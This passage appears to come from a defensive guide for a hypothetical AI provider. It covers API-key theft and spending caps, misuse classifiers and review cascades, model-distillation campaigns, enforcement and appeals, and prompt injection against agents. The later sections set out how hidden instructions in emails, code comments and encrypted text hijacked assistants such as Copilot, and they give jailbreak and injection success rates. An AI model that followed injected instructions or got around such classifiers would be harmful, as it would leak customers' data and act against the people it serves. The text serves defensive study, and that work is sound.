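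Decoy keys produce fewer false alarms than any of these signs. The provider can leave a few in its settings files and on its research machines, where no program uses them. Apart from the provider's own scanners and the occasional curious engineer, only an intruder will try one.

### How quickly the loss grows

Google's report describes more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and nearly $1 million in costs to one victim. Duggan attributes both figures to a single run by Jet Night. Sugue reports them separately, so the money may have built up over a longer time. A single run would mean about $2 a call, which is high but possible for coding agents that send very long prompts to an expensive model. It is best to treat $1 million in eight hours as a bad case to plan for:

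$1,000,000 ÷ 8 hours = $125,000 an hour, or about $2,083 a minute.

The table compares this with slower thefts. Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* describes one involving three developers in Mexico.

| Theft | Loss per hour | Loss in 15 minutes | Time to reach a $5,000 cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jet Night, if nearly $1 million took eight hours | $125,000 | $31,000 | 2.4 minutes |
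| Google's cases of $100,000 in a day | $4,200 | $1,000 | 1.2 hours |
| The Mexican developers, $82,000 in two days | $1,700 | $430 | 2.9 hours |
| METR, about $600,000 in three weeks | $1,200 | $300 | 4.2 hours |

METR's theft was the slowest of these but still cost more than half as much as the fastest, because it ran for three weeks.

The invented provider promises to switch off a key within 15 minutes of judging it stolen, but the loss starts with the thief's first request. Its alert goes off when a key that normally makes 200 requests a day makes 20,000 in an hour. At Jet Night's pace of 62,500 calls an hour, a thief would trigger the alert after 19 minutes, at a cost of $40,000. The 15 minutes allowed for switching off the key would bring the total to about $71,000. If the alert were set at 1,000 requests an hour, it would go off in under a minute, after $2,000 in losses. Almost all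 of the loss would then come from the 15 minutes that people take to respond.

Jet Night's calls came to about 17 a second, which is about 7,500 times the normal rate for an average account. They would be hard to spot in a graph of the provider's total traffic, because the provider already receives 116 calls a second and an extra 17 would look like an ordinary rise in use.

A spending cap can also take effect late. If the billing system adds up use every ten minutes, a thief could spend almost another $21,000 after reaching a $5,000 cap. The software that accepts requests should therefore keep its own running total and refuse new requests once the total reaches the cap.

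### Stopping a thief without stopping the customer

Alerts do the least harm to honest customers, but they only work if someone reads them. An email sent to a customer's accounts department at 11 p.m. may go unread until 8 a.m., by which time Jet Night's eight-hour run would be over. Too many alerts also make theft easier to miss. METR's staff were used to heavy usage and meaningless error messages, so they mistook three weeks of theft for ordinary testing. METR has since added spending alerts where it can and worked to remove noisy ones.

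Spending caps work even when no one is monitoring an account, but they block legitimate surges in use as well as theft. If a shop reaches its cap during a sale, its assistant stops answering customers and the shop loses money. Unit 42 explains that many providers set no limit for this reason and bill customers at the end of the month.

Hourly spending caps protect customers better than monthly ones. Suppose a customer never spends more than $20 in an hour. An hourly cap of $100 leaves room for spending to rise fivefold and limits an eight-hour theft to $800. With a monthly cap of $5,000, a thief could take all $5,000 in minutes and leave the customer without service until someone raised the cap. Customers should be able to raise a cap quickly, but a thief who controls the account could try to raise it too. The provider should therefore require a new login with a hardware key before raising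 a cap, and tell a second person at the customer's company.

Caps also have to cover the whole account. Sugue describes an attacker who created and deleted short-lived service accounts, which are logins for programs, while watching the billing page to see how much the victim was losing. A cap on each login would have started again from zero whenever the attacker created a new one.

Automatic suspension is the fastest response, but it also does the most harm when the detector is wrong. If a detector wrongly flags one account in 10,000 each day, the invented provider would wrongly suspend 35 customers a week. If it also caught two real thefts that week, about 95% of the suspensions would be mistakes. Even an hour's suspension is serious for a clinic that books appointments through the service.

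The provider could instead limit the key to the number of requests the customer makes in their usual busiest hour while someone phones the owner. If that is 60 requests, even calls at $2 each would cost only $120 an hour. The customer may see errors because the thief uses part of the same allowance, but most small customers would prefer that to losing the service. Full suspension is reasonable when the evidence is much stronger, for example when the key has appeared in a public code repository and requests are coming from a network the customer has never used. Okta reports that some AI providers already log affected users out and remove their payment cards. This suits an individual's chat account better than a company's, where removing the card might stop every program using the account.

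### Checking identity at sign-up

Identity checks make it harder to collect free credits by signing up as invented customers, but they don't stop someone from using a stolen key, because the key belongs to a real customer's account.

Automated sign-ups are also common outside AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Half of Customer Signups Are Now Fraudulent* reports Okta's finding that bots made 46% of customer registration attempts in 2024. The headline is overstated because the figure counts attempts rather than completed sign-ups.

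A limit on sign-ups from one IP address would have hindered the attack on the video company, which came from 251 addresses. It would also block students at a university where thousands of people share an address. Refusing disposable email addresses annoys few people, but refusing whole email services would be unfair. For example, a ban on China's qq.com, which the attackers used, would also shut out a great many honest people.

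Stronger checks exclude more people. Requiring a payment card shuts out those who don't have one, and a passport scan also gives the provider another sensitive document to protect. Okta recommends passkeys, which let people log in with a device instead of a password, and has not yet seen them in any sign-up fraud it tracks. Okta sells login products, and fraudsters may adapt once more services require passkeys. Still, passkeys burden honest customers less than passport scans.

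The provider can also make fake accounts less profitable by releasing free credit in stages. If new customers get $5 at first and another $95 after a month of ordinary use, 1,000 fake accounts get $5,000 on the first day instead of $100,000. Honest customers may then have too little credit to run a large test in their first week, so sales staff should be able to release the rest early to a customer they have spoken to.

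### When thieves hijack the machines

Some thieves target computing power directly rather than customers' keys. Muncaster quotes Google on attackers who use stolen access to set up new accelerators in the victim's name. Duggan describes others who linked their own cloud projects to victims' billing accounts. Thieves also search for model servers left open to the internet without a login. Pillar Security's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* recorded 35,000 attack sessions, an average of 972 a day, in a campaign that supplied a marketplace called silver.inc.

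The invented provider rents its machines, so it is as exposed to this as its customers. It already compares its list of machines with the cloud company's bill every day, but that isn't often enough. If a thief starts 100 machines at an illustrative $50 an hour each, the provider loses $120,000 between two comparisons. It should ask the cloud company to limit the number of machines to slightly more than it needs at its busiest, and to refuse new ones in regions it doesn't use. The limit may slow rapid growth, so someone has to review it before each launch. An alert for every new project linked to the billing account adds little work, since a company of this size creates only a few projects a month.

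### Who should pay?

The Mexican developers normally spent about $180 a month. After someone used their key for two days in February, they owed $82,000, and they said Google had offered no adjustment. Unit 42 finds that victims have very little chance of getting their money back and that the charges could bankrupt a small business. The theft from METR cost it nothing directly, because the model's developer had provided the credits for free.

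Providers have a fair argument for charging the customer. The customer chose where to keep the key, and the provider can't inspect the customer's laptop. If providers refunded every theft, some customers would take less care. A few would also use the service heavily and then claim their key was stolen, which would be hard to disprove if the requests came through a proxy.

The argument for making the provider bear the loss is stronger when it set no limit on use. The provider can see a key's use rise a thousandfold within minutes, while the customer may learn of it only from the bill. It can also add a default cap for all its customers at once. If it collects the full retail price for stolen use, it may profit from the theft and so have less reason to look for thieves. By contrast, US law limits a consumer's liability for unauthorised credit card use to $50, which gives card companies good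 reason to invest in detecting fraud.

A sensible contract would start every account with a spending cap, perhaps ten times its usual monthly bill. The customer would pay for stolen use up to the cap, and the provider would pay for anything above it. The Mexican developers would then have owed at most about $1,800. Customers would still have a reason to protect their keys, and the provider would have a reason to make its caps work within seconds. Once a customer reports a theft, the provider should also pay for anything the thief uses after the promised 15 minutes.

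Deciding who should bear the loss is hardest when the customer has no spending cap. METR could not set a spending limit on its key, and in that case the provider should bear the loss. A large customer that deliberately removes its cap before a launch has accepted the risk and should pay. If a thief removed the cap, who pays should depend on how easy the provider made it to remove. A provider that let someone remove a $5,000 limit with only a stolen login session should pay for the charges that followed.

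## Detecting customers who misuse or copy the model

A provider can switch off a stolen key, but when harmful requests come from the account's real owner, it has to judge what the customer is asking for. Large providers do this in layers. Classifiers score every request and answer, and a slower, more accurate check rechecks whatever they flag. Other software reviews how each account behaves over days or weeks. Human investigators handle the few remaining cases.

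### Classifiers on requests and answers

The best-documented system is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which the company built mainly to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its researchers wrote a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what the model may help with. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making the chemicals on the strictest list of the chemical weapons treaty. A model then wrote many examples of allowed and forbidden requests and answers, and the researchers used them to train two classifiers, one for requests and one for answers.

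Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. *Exstill* (2026), which summarises how the largest developers screen their traffic, reports that the share of jailbreaks that succeeded fell from 86% to 4.4%. The classifiers therefore stopped about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The service also refused an extra 0.38% of real traffic and needed 23.7% more computing. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the researchers estimated the extra computing from 1,000 real pairs of requests and answers by counting the text tokens each classifier would have to process.

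Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the successor, which uses one classifier to read the question and answer together, because an answer can look harmless on its own. In tests with human attackers, this change more than halved the number of successful jailbreaks, but it increased computation by half. The researchers therefore put a probe in front of the classifier. The probe is a small calculation on the numbers a model produces internally while it works on an answer. The model produces those numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. The larger classifier then checks only the exchanges that the probe flags.

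| | First version | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to attack | 4.4% of synthetic jailbreaks succeeded | Testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts |
| Jailbreaks that work on almost any question | One, in a public contest | None so far |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.38% more than without it | 0.05% |
| Added computing | 23.7% | About 1% |

The first row compares two different tests, so it doesn't show how much stronger the successor is. The fall in wrong refusals is easier to interpret. At the invented provider's 10 million requests a day, they would drop from 38,000 (0.38%) to 5,000 (0.05%). The 1% cost is an estimate for Claude Opus 4.0, a large model, and the same classifier could add a larger share to the cost of running a smaller model.

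A provider should be cautious about expecting similar results for fraud or spam, because the boundary is less clear than it is for weapons chemistry. A request for a persuasive email to pensioners, for example, could come from a charity or a swindler. Probes also require access to the model's internals. The invented provider has this access because it runs the model itself, but a company that buys answers through another firm's interface can check only the text.

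### The slower second check

Long before language models, engineers used checks that need little computation to reduce how often they ran more demanding ones. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 system for finding objects in pictures, which quickly rejected most of the image and focused its computation on the rest. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the technical paper on Anthropic's successor system, reports that a probe followed by a small classifier was more robust than the small classifier alone and used a hundredth of the computation.

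OpenAI's second check is a model that reasons about whether a request breaks the company's safety rules. It takes so much time and computing that smaller classifiers first filter what it assesses. Even so, it sometimes finishes after the customer has the answer, when the provider can only use the result to block the next one. A sensible rule is to hold back answers on the most serious subjects until the second check is complete, and to check the rest after they are sent.

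The second check receives only the traffic that the first one flags, so it cannot catch what the first one missed. The provider should therefore set the first check to err toward flagging. An honest customer whose request goes to the second check notices at most a short delay.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that 1 in 100,000 of the invented provider's 10 million daily requests is harmful, which makes 100 harmful requests a day. The first classifier catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless requests. The second check keeps 95% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones, and a person then spends ten minutes on each remaining alarm.

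| Stage | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | Hours of review a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 100 | 9,999,900 | |
| Flagged by the first classifier | 95 | about 10,000 | about 1,680 |
| Kept by the second check | about 90 | about 100 | about 32 |

The chance that an alarm is true is the number of true alarms divided by the number of all alarms:

95 ÷ (95 + 10,000) ≈ 0.9% after the first classifier, and 90 ÷ (90 + 100) ≈ 47% after the second check.

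If each reviewer spends six hours a day on alarms, the provider needs 280 reviewers without the second check and six with it.

A classifier that caught 99% of harmful requests instead of 95% would find four more a day, while halving its rate of false flags would remove 5,000 false alarms a day. Reducing false alarms is clearly worth more for spam, but when a request could help someone make a weapon, the four extra detections may matter more than anything else in the table. The provider should therefore set a separate threshold for each subject.

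The 1% figure is the least reliable part of this calculation, because the second check may repeat the first one's mistakes if both learned from the same examples. If it cleared only 90% of the false alarms, about 1,000 would remain and the provider would need 30 reviewers. Staff should test the second check on the first one's actual false alarms, because a random sample of traffic would make it look much better than it is. In Anthropic's tests, the probe and the larger classifier worked well together because they tended to make different mistakes, even though they had trained on the same data.

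A provider also doesn't know how many harmful requests it receives. At the rates above, the two checks together miss about ten a day, or one in a million, which is too few to find by reading random conversations. Staff can estimate the miss rate by sending known harmful requests from test accounts and counting how many reach a reviewer.

### From a flagged request to an investigation

Customers who find wording that gets a harmful request past detection will use it again, so misses cluster. Even if 90% of harmful requests reach a reviewer, a customer who sends three will escape notice more often than the one time in a thousand expected if misses were independent. Account reviews therefore have to draw on more than the text. They can compare an account's use with the business the customer described at sign-up, add up minor flags over several weeks, and look for payment cards or addresses shared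 with banned accounts. Grouping similar conversations, as Anthropic does with Clio, can also reveal accounts that no filter flagged.

Some misuse can't be detected from any single exchange. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an app studio in China that ran more than 20 dating apps. The apps were advertised as fully human, but about three in four profiles were Claude. Over two weeks in April, more than 4,700 invented personalities talked to at least 25,000 people. Even a classifier that scored each message perfectly would have found very little, because the developer's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play app and nothing in a conversation showed that the user was paying and thought the match was real.

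Blocked requests are also worth investigating because they can reveal wider misuse. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a customer's request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The application presented the researchers as civilians, but the work was to take place at a military institute. Staff therefore kept investigating and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it.

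An investigator has to establish who is behind the account, which other accounts belong to the same people, what they have already obtained and whether anyone outside is in danger. The invented provider's investigators follow its approval rules for reading traces. They write down the innocent explanation they considered and why they rejected it, because the person hearing an appeal will need that.

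### What the 2026 threat reports show

Anthropic's report covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. They include Russian espionage against Ukrainian and European governments, and extortion by criminals who had stolen companies' data. Google's threat tracker also describes AI-assisted hacking.

OpenAI has reported several cases of covert propaganda. In February it said it had banned accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), the accounts' users sometimes generated batches of short comments that then appeared on X and Telegram under names with no open connection to Rybar. Investigators could trace this only by comparing ChatGPT's output with what other sites published. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an inquiry that began with AI-written social media posts and led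 to a self-described expert institute whose website carried copied academic work. The campaign seems to have reached few people.

The model is often a small part of these operations. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, describes a fake research centre in Latin America. The local staff it recruited produced much of what it published themselves, and apparently did not know that Russians were in charge. Closing the ChatGPT accounts removed only one of the operators' tools. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that attackers may use different companies' models for different steps. The dating studio used Claude for conversation, a second model to suggest replies to its human workers and a third for pictures, so each provider had only part of the evidence. Providers therefore have good reason to share findings, as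 Anthropic did with the other companies in that case.

The reports are less encouraging about how quickly Anthropic detects misuse. A French-speaking hacktivist used Claude against European political parties and media for a month, entirely on stolen keys. Members of a criminal group used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack others. These durations are only a rough guide to how late Anthropic noticed, but attackers can do damage much faster. In one break-in, the same group went from first access to bulk theft in a few hours. In another, it went from a single stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A ban after three weeks protects later victims, but to protect the current one, the provider needs to block the attack automatically while it is happening and accept the false alarms that come with doing so.

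Nobody can calculate a detection rate from these reports, because they contain only cases the companies found and chose to publish. Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable ones, not as typical misuse. The reports are mainly useful to a smaller provider as test material. For each case, its staff can check which of their own records would have shown the misuse.

### How distillation campaigns look in the traffic

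A company that trains its own model on another model's answers needs many of them, and it spreads the requests over many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account over the whole period, about as many as an average customer of the invented provider sends in three and a half days.

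The September report describes larger campaigns. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. It also found that Moonshot had silently passed some of its customers' requests to Claude, shown those customers Claude's answers and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. The last column below is a simple average calculated from Anthropic's counts.

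| Campaign | Requests | Accounts | Requests per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its daily peak | Nearly 3 million | More than 3,500 | About 850 |
| Xiaomi, over 20 days | More than 400,000 | More than 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot's forwarded requests, over ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |

An ordinary customer of the invented provider sends 200 requests a day, more than the accounts in the last two rows. An alert on heavy use would have missed both campaigns.

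A provider can detect accounts that are copying its model by what they have in common. DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised traffic and shared payment methods. Hundreds of accounts may send tens of thousands of variations of one prompt, all exercising the same narrow skill, such as coding or using tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours. CyberInsider lists further signs from the American government's advice, including company-sized traffic on consumer subscriptions, new accounts that immediately hit their limits, and automated activity around the clock. Legitimate customers can show each of these signs too. A university class may send 200 variations of the same exercise in an afternoon, and many developers switch to a new model on its first day.

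Anthropic used internet addresses, request metadata and information from other companies to identify who was behind the accounts. It traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, which Anthropic presents as unusually early, but the campaign still came to more than 13 million exchanges. Alibaba had already used what it collected in three versions of Qwen, according to the September report.

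### Countermeasures against copying

Closing accounts one at a time achieves little against an organised campaign. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind a group of accounts and act against all of them together. It also asks the holders of suspicious accounts to verify their identity and bans those who don't.

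A provider can also make the model's answers less useful to someone trying to copy it. Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, because the full text is especially useful for training. This also affects honest customers, since developers trying to find out why an agent made a mistake would often like to read the full reasoning.

In a joint advisory on model copying by Chinese companies, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) advise providers to "subtly alter responses" for suspected copiers. According to CyberInsider, this could mean shallower reasoning or a weaker model, and the agencies suggest it only for high-confidence cases.

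Secretly giving suspected accounts worse answers is a poor choice for most providers. If the detector wrongly flagged one account in a thousand, 50 of the invented provider's customers would unknowingly pay full price for bad answers. They couldn't appeal, and some might rely on the answers for medical or legal work. The agencies also report that the copiers already test for altered responses. An identity check is fairer, because an honest customer notices it and can usually pass.

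The invented provider has little reason to spend money on detecting attempts to copy its model, because anyone can download the base model and a copier would gain only the fine-tuning. Networks of fake accounts still matter to the provider because their operators also use them to resell access and collect free credit.

### The American accusation and China's reply

The agencies published their advice on 8 September 2026. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of text tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They called distillation the core of these companies' strategy for developing AI.

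China's commerce ministry called the charges groundless the next day, Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, published by the state-run Global Times. The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including American ones, and promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. In July it had said that many American companies trained on the output of Chinese models. Chen and Li also object that the agencies offered no evidence.

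The reply is correct about the technique, and the agencies also call distillation legitimate and useful. They object to its use without permission, through resellers and disguised accounts, in violation of the terms of service. Their complaint does not cover a Chinese developer that trains on a rival's answers under its own name where the terms allow it.

The evidence is also uneven. Anthropic has published counts, dates and descriptions of how it traced the accounts. The agencies mostly list companies and models, and at least one entry can't be right. They say DeepSeek copied Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release that model until September 2025. The mistake doesn't clear DeepSeek, but it suggests that a provider should rely on its own records when deciding whether to ban a customer named on the list.

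The charge of a double standard is partly fair to the American developers too. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's complaint alongside the company's agreement to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case brought by authors who accused it of using pirated copies of their books. Developers that trained on other people's writing without asking have a weak case for calling all unapproved learning from their own output theft. Their complaint about fake accounts and stolen payment cards is much stronger, because those are fraud whatever the accounts are used for.

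### Warnings, restrictions, bans and appeals

Once reviewers confirm a case, the provider has to decide what action to take against the customer. The invented provider uses four steps and can start with any of them, depending on how serious the harm is. The deadlines are illustrative.

| Step | When to use it | Who decides | How the customer can respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | A first, minor breach, such as bulk advertising | A reviewer | Explain, with an answer in two working days |
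| Restriction | Repeated breaches, or unclear evidence of something worse | A reviewer | Verify identity or describe the project |
| Suspension | Signs of serious harm in progress | The reviewer on duty, at any hour | Appeal, with an answer in one day |
| Ban | Confirmed serious misuse | Head of customer misuse and one colleague | Appeal to someone outside the team, with an answer in five working days |

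A warning is the right response to a customer who didn't know the rule, and it takes little effort. But someone planning an attack would learn from a warning that the provider has noticed, so in serious cases the provider should act first and explain afterwards.

The explanation should name the rule, the approximate dates and the kind of activity, so that an honest customer can respond to it. "You violated our terms" is too vague for a customer to show that the charge is mistaken. The explanation should leave out which signals led to the account being detected.

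Business accounts need more care because thousands of people may share one. If a single user of a homework app asks for help with a weapon, closing the app's account cuts off every pupil. The provider can ask developers to give each user a random number that stays the same and include it with that user's requests. The provider can then tell the developer which user to remove, without learning anyone's name, and act against the developer only if the developer does not act.

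Mistakes will happen at every step. If the provider bans 20 accounts a day and is right 95% of the time, it wrongly bans seven customers a week. Some of them will have built a business on the service. Appeals should go to someone who took no part in the ban and has the authority to reverse it. EU data protection law also gives people the right to human review of fully automated decisions that seriously affect them, which might include losing an account they use for work.

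A good way to check the accuracy of bans is to have a second reviewer recheck 50 randomly chosen ones each month, including bans that nobody appealed. This is better than measuring the share of appeals that succeed, which is misleading because many wrongly banned customers switch to a competitor instead of appealing, while a determined fraudster may appeal every time.

Banned customers also come back. The operator of the scientists' platform returned within days, and within weeks was using new accounts under new identities. The provider should keep enough information about banned customers to recognise them if they return, and should set an expiry date for that information as it does for other records. It should be slow to ban an account over a single shared detail, because colleagues share an office address and families share a payment card.

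### Private conversations and legitimate research

The main objection to this monitoring is that people tell these services things they wouldn't tell a friend. The usual reply is that software does nearly all the reading. In the calculation above, people look at 190 of 10 million daily requests. Email companies have also scanned messages for spam and viruses for decades without much protest.

That reply is only partly convincing. About 100 of those 190 daily requests are harmless, so strangers would read about 36,500 innocent requests a year at this one provider. Investigations cover far more than single requests. Anthropic recently searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Its report also describes work by people who did not know they were using Claude, because Moonshot or DeepSeek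 had forwarded their requests. One was an engineer at a large Chinese state company, whose internal code and working passwords were in the text.

Without reading conversations, however, Anthropic would not have found the dating network, whose 25,000 or more targets also had interests at stake. A provider can limit the intrusion by searching only for a short, published list of serious harms, showing reviewers the flagged passage before anything else, and publishing how many conversations its staff opened each year. The list matters most because, once the system exists, a government or a sales department may want to use it to look for something else. Customers who can't accept any human reading can ask for zero data retention, but the provider may reasonably refuse them its most dangerous capabilities, since it would have almost no way to notice misuse.

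Legitimate researchers complain instead that the filters refuse their requests. An average refusal rate of 0.05% doesn't show how unevenly refusals are spread across customers. Suppose all 5,000 of the invented provider's daily wrong refusals affected 500 biology laboratory accounts that together send 100,000 requests a day. Those accounts would have one request in 20 refused, while a bookkeeper might never see a refusal.

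A report from Anthropic describes scientists who used Claude to redesign venoms and toxins, mostly for medical aims such as new painkillers, though the same methods could produce poisons. Anthropic's classifier let most of this work through because the company had built it to stop beginners from obtaining known weapons. Anthropic concludes that no classifier can reliably detect an expert's intent. It now thinks the only safe way to offer the most advanced biology capabilities is through programmes for trusted users, in which the provider checks who customers are and where they work, and keeps enough data to notice misuse.

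Trusted access is the best available option for a vaccine laboratory, but it favours people with a well-known employer. Anthropic banned the toxin researchers for using Claude from countries it doesn't serve, and it does not claim that the scientists in its biology cases meant any harm. A careful researcher in one of those countries has no programme to apply to. Elsewhere, a provider can at least let independent researchers qualify through a published record or a reference from an established scientist, and give a reason when it turns someone down. It should also set a deadline for deciding, because a three-month wait is in effect a refusal.

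## Monitoring agents that read outside content and act through tools

An outsider can use an honest customer's agent to do harm by placing a prompt injection where the agent will read it, such as in an email, a web page, a shared file or a code comment. If the injection works, the agent follows it with the customer's permissions. In a chat assistant, a successful injection produces a wrong answer, which a person may notice before acting on it, but an agent may forward mail or delete files before anyone notices.

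The usual signs of theft and misuse don't help much here, because the request comes from the right key and network and the customer's own words are harmless. Staff have to look at what the agent read and what it did next.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email with a hidden request for the last month of internal messages. The attacker doesn't have to pick a victim, because they can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and it can work on any agent that summarises it.

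### Attacks on deployed assistants

Criminals already send such emails. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing messages aimed at both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes an invoice fraud that Sublime Security, an email security company, observed on 22 October. The emails, sent mostly to financial controllers, asked for about $88,000 and contained instructions that were invisible to people but readable by an email agent. An agent can help this kind of fraud even without tools, because describing the invoice as genuine in a summary may be enough to get it paid.

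The best-known flaw in a deployed assistant is EchoLeak, which researchers at Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot and reported to Microsoft in early 2025. An attacker could send an employee an ordinary-looking email containing hidden instructions. If the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot would retrieve the email along with internal documents and follow the instructions, putting information from those documents into the address of an image. The employee's browser would then fetch the image automatically, sending the information to the attacker. The employee never had to open the email but did have to ask Copilot something, although Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, describes the attack as needing no user interaction. The attack could reach any mail, files and chats that Copilot could open for that person. Microsoft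 repaired the flaw on its own servers by June 2025 and said that no customers had been affected.

Legit Security found a similar flaw, CamoLeak, in GitHub's coding assistant Copilot Chat the same year. An outsider could hide a comment in a proposed change to a project. If a developer asked the assistant about the change, the assistant could search the developer's private code for credentials and send them out through requests for images. GitHub responded in August 2025 by turning off images in Copilot Chat.

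In both cases the data left through the company's own servers, so a list of trusted web domains didn't stop it. Outside researchers discovered both flaws before either company's monitoring raised an alarm.

Newer products have had the same problem. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that four research teams compromised AI agents, including Claude for Chrome, within ten days in July. Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026) describes an attack that extracted full chat histories from the assistant Grok. The instructions were encrypted and the model decrypted them itself, so a filter that scans incoming text for suspicious sentences would have found only gibberish.

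### How often the attacks work

Anthropic publishes the most detailed success rates. The figures below are for Fable 5.1 and date from September 2026. The defences are probes that inspect tool output before the model acts on it. The browsing test also used a classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

| Test | Without injection defences | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, success within 15 attempts | 1.0% | Not reported |
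| Coding, attacker trained on the test scenarios | 9.26% of attempts | 2.05% |
| Coding, a stronger version of that attacker | 56.87% of attempts | 12.80% |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 0.07% of attempts | 0.07% |
| Browsing the web | 2.64% of attempts | 0% |

Gray Swan, a security company, built its benchmark with British and American government institutes and several model developers. The benchmark contains 1,804 attacks that people wrote for public competitions. Among other developers' models, the most resistant had an attack success rate of 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most had rates between 24% and 53%.

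The coding results are much worse because the attacker had practised on the same 40 scenarios and got 200 attempts at each. Even with the probes on, the stronger attacker succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40. Real attackers usually don't know how an agent is set up, and each failed attempt may expose them. But someone who buys the same agent can practise on it in private, so a patient attacker could reach similar rates.

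A separate safety feature caused many of these failures. Anthropic's classifier for cyber misuse passes suspicious requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the harder coding test, it passed on about 64% of requests, and every successful attack came through the older model. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered, but this doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 is immune, since the classifier may have diverted the most dangerous attacks. A provider should test the whole service, including any model that takes over when a filter triggers.

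The 0% for browsing is also uncertain. Anthropic tested 110 scenarios, and if 2.7% of all such scenarios were vulnerable, a test of that size would find none about one time in twenty (0.973^110 ≈ 0.05). The attacks were also first developed against an older model. Scores can change with the test. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives Claude Opus 5 a rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. Anthropic's later card reports 4.8% for the same model, on a version with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks that also counts answers from fallback models.

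Agents have become much harder to hijack within a year. VentureBeat reported in February that attackers could hijack Claude Opus 4.6 through a computer's screen in 57.1% of cases within 200 attempts, even with safeguards. A similar test of Fable 5.1 found a successful attack in two of 14 scenarios, or 14%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test. Cheaper models also matter because agents make many calls. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 has improved at resisting injection.

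According to Cross, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect injections in OpenAI's own test, so nearly three in a hundred succeeded. That figure can't be compared directly with Anthropic's because the attacks differ. PromptArmor, which sells AI security services, published *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of office tasks that reports successful attacks on frontier models from every provider. OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved.

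The invented provider runs a different model, so it has to measure how often attacks succeed against its own agent. Suppose 1% do. An attacker who emails 1,000 customers can then expect to hijack ten agents. Even at a 0.1% success rate, the chance of hijacking at least one would be 63% if the attempts were independent (1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63). The provider therefore needs limits that still hold after the model has followed an attacker's instruction.

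### Identity and permissions

Monitoring starts with giving each agent its own identity. If an agent logs in with a bookkeeper's password, its actions look the same as hers in her mail company's records, and staff can't cut it off without locking her out. The mail company should issue a credential that names both the agent and the person it works for, and that expires when the task ends. Each customer's agent needs its own credential, because if the AI provider used one service account to open every mailbox, a single leak would expose them all. To check this, an assessor can pick 20 actions from the mail company's log and ask which agent, customer and task each one belongs to.

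The provider gives the agent only the permissions the task requires. Ordinary software should set these from the customer's request before the agent reads any outside content, and the software that runs the tools should enforce them. A sentence in the prompt such as "never send files" doesn't reliably enforce a limit, because an injected instruction may override it.

| Customer's request | What the agent may do | What it may not do |
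|---|---|---|
| Summarise today's mail | Read today's messages | Send mail, open files, read older mail |
| Draft a reply to one supplier | Read that supplier's messages, save a draft | Send mail, read anyone else's messages |
| Answer suppliers' questions about unpaid invoices | Read mail about invoices, open the invoice list, reply to known addresses | Write to new addresses, open other files |

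Many requests don't fit such a table. "Sort out my inbox" could mean many things. If the permissions are too narrow, the agent stops halfway and customers learn to grant everything at the start. It is better to let the agent ask for one more permission during a task. If it asks right after reading a stranger's email, the service should log the request as suspicious and show the customer that email.

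### Approvals and destinations

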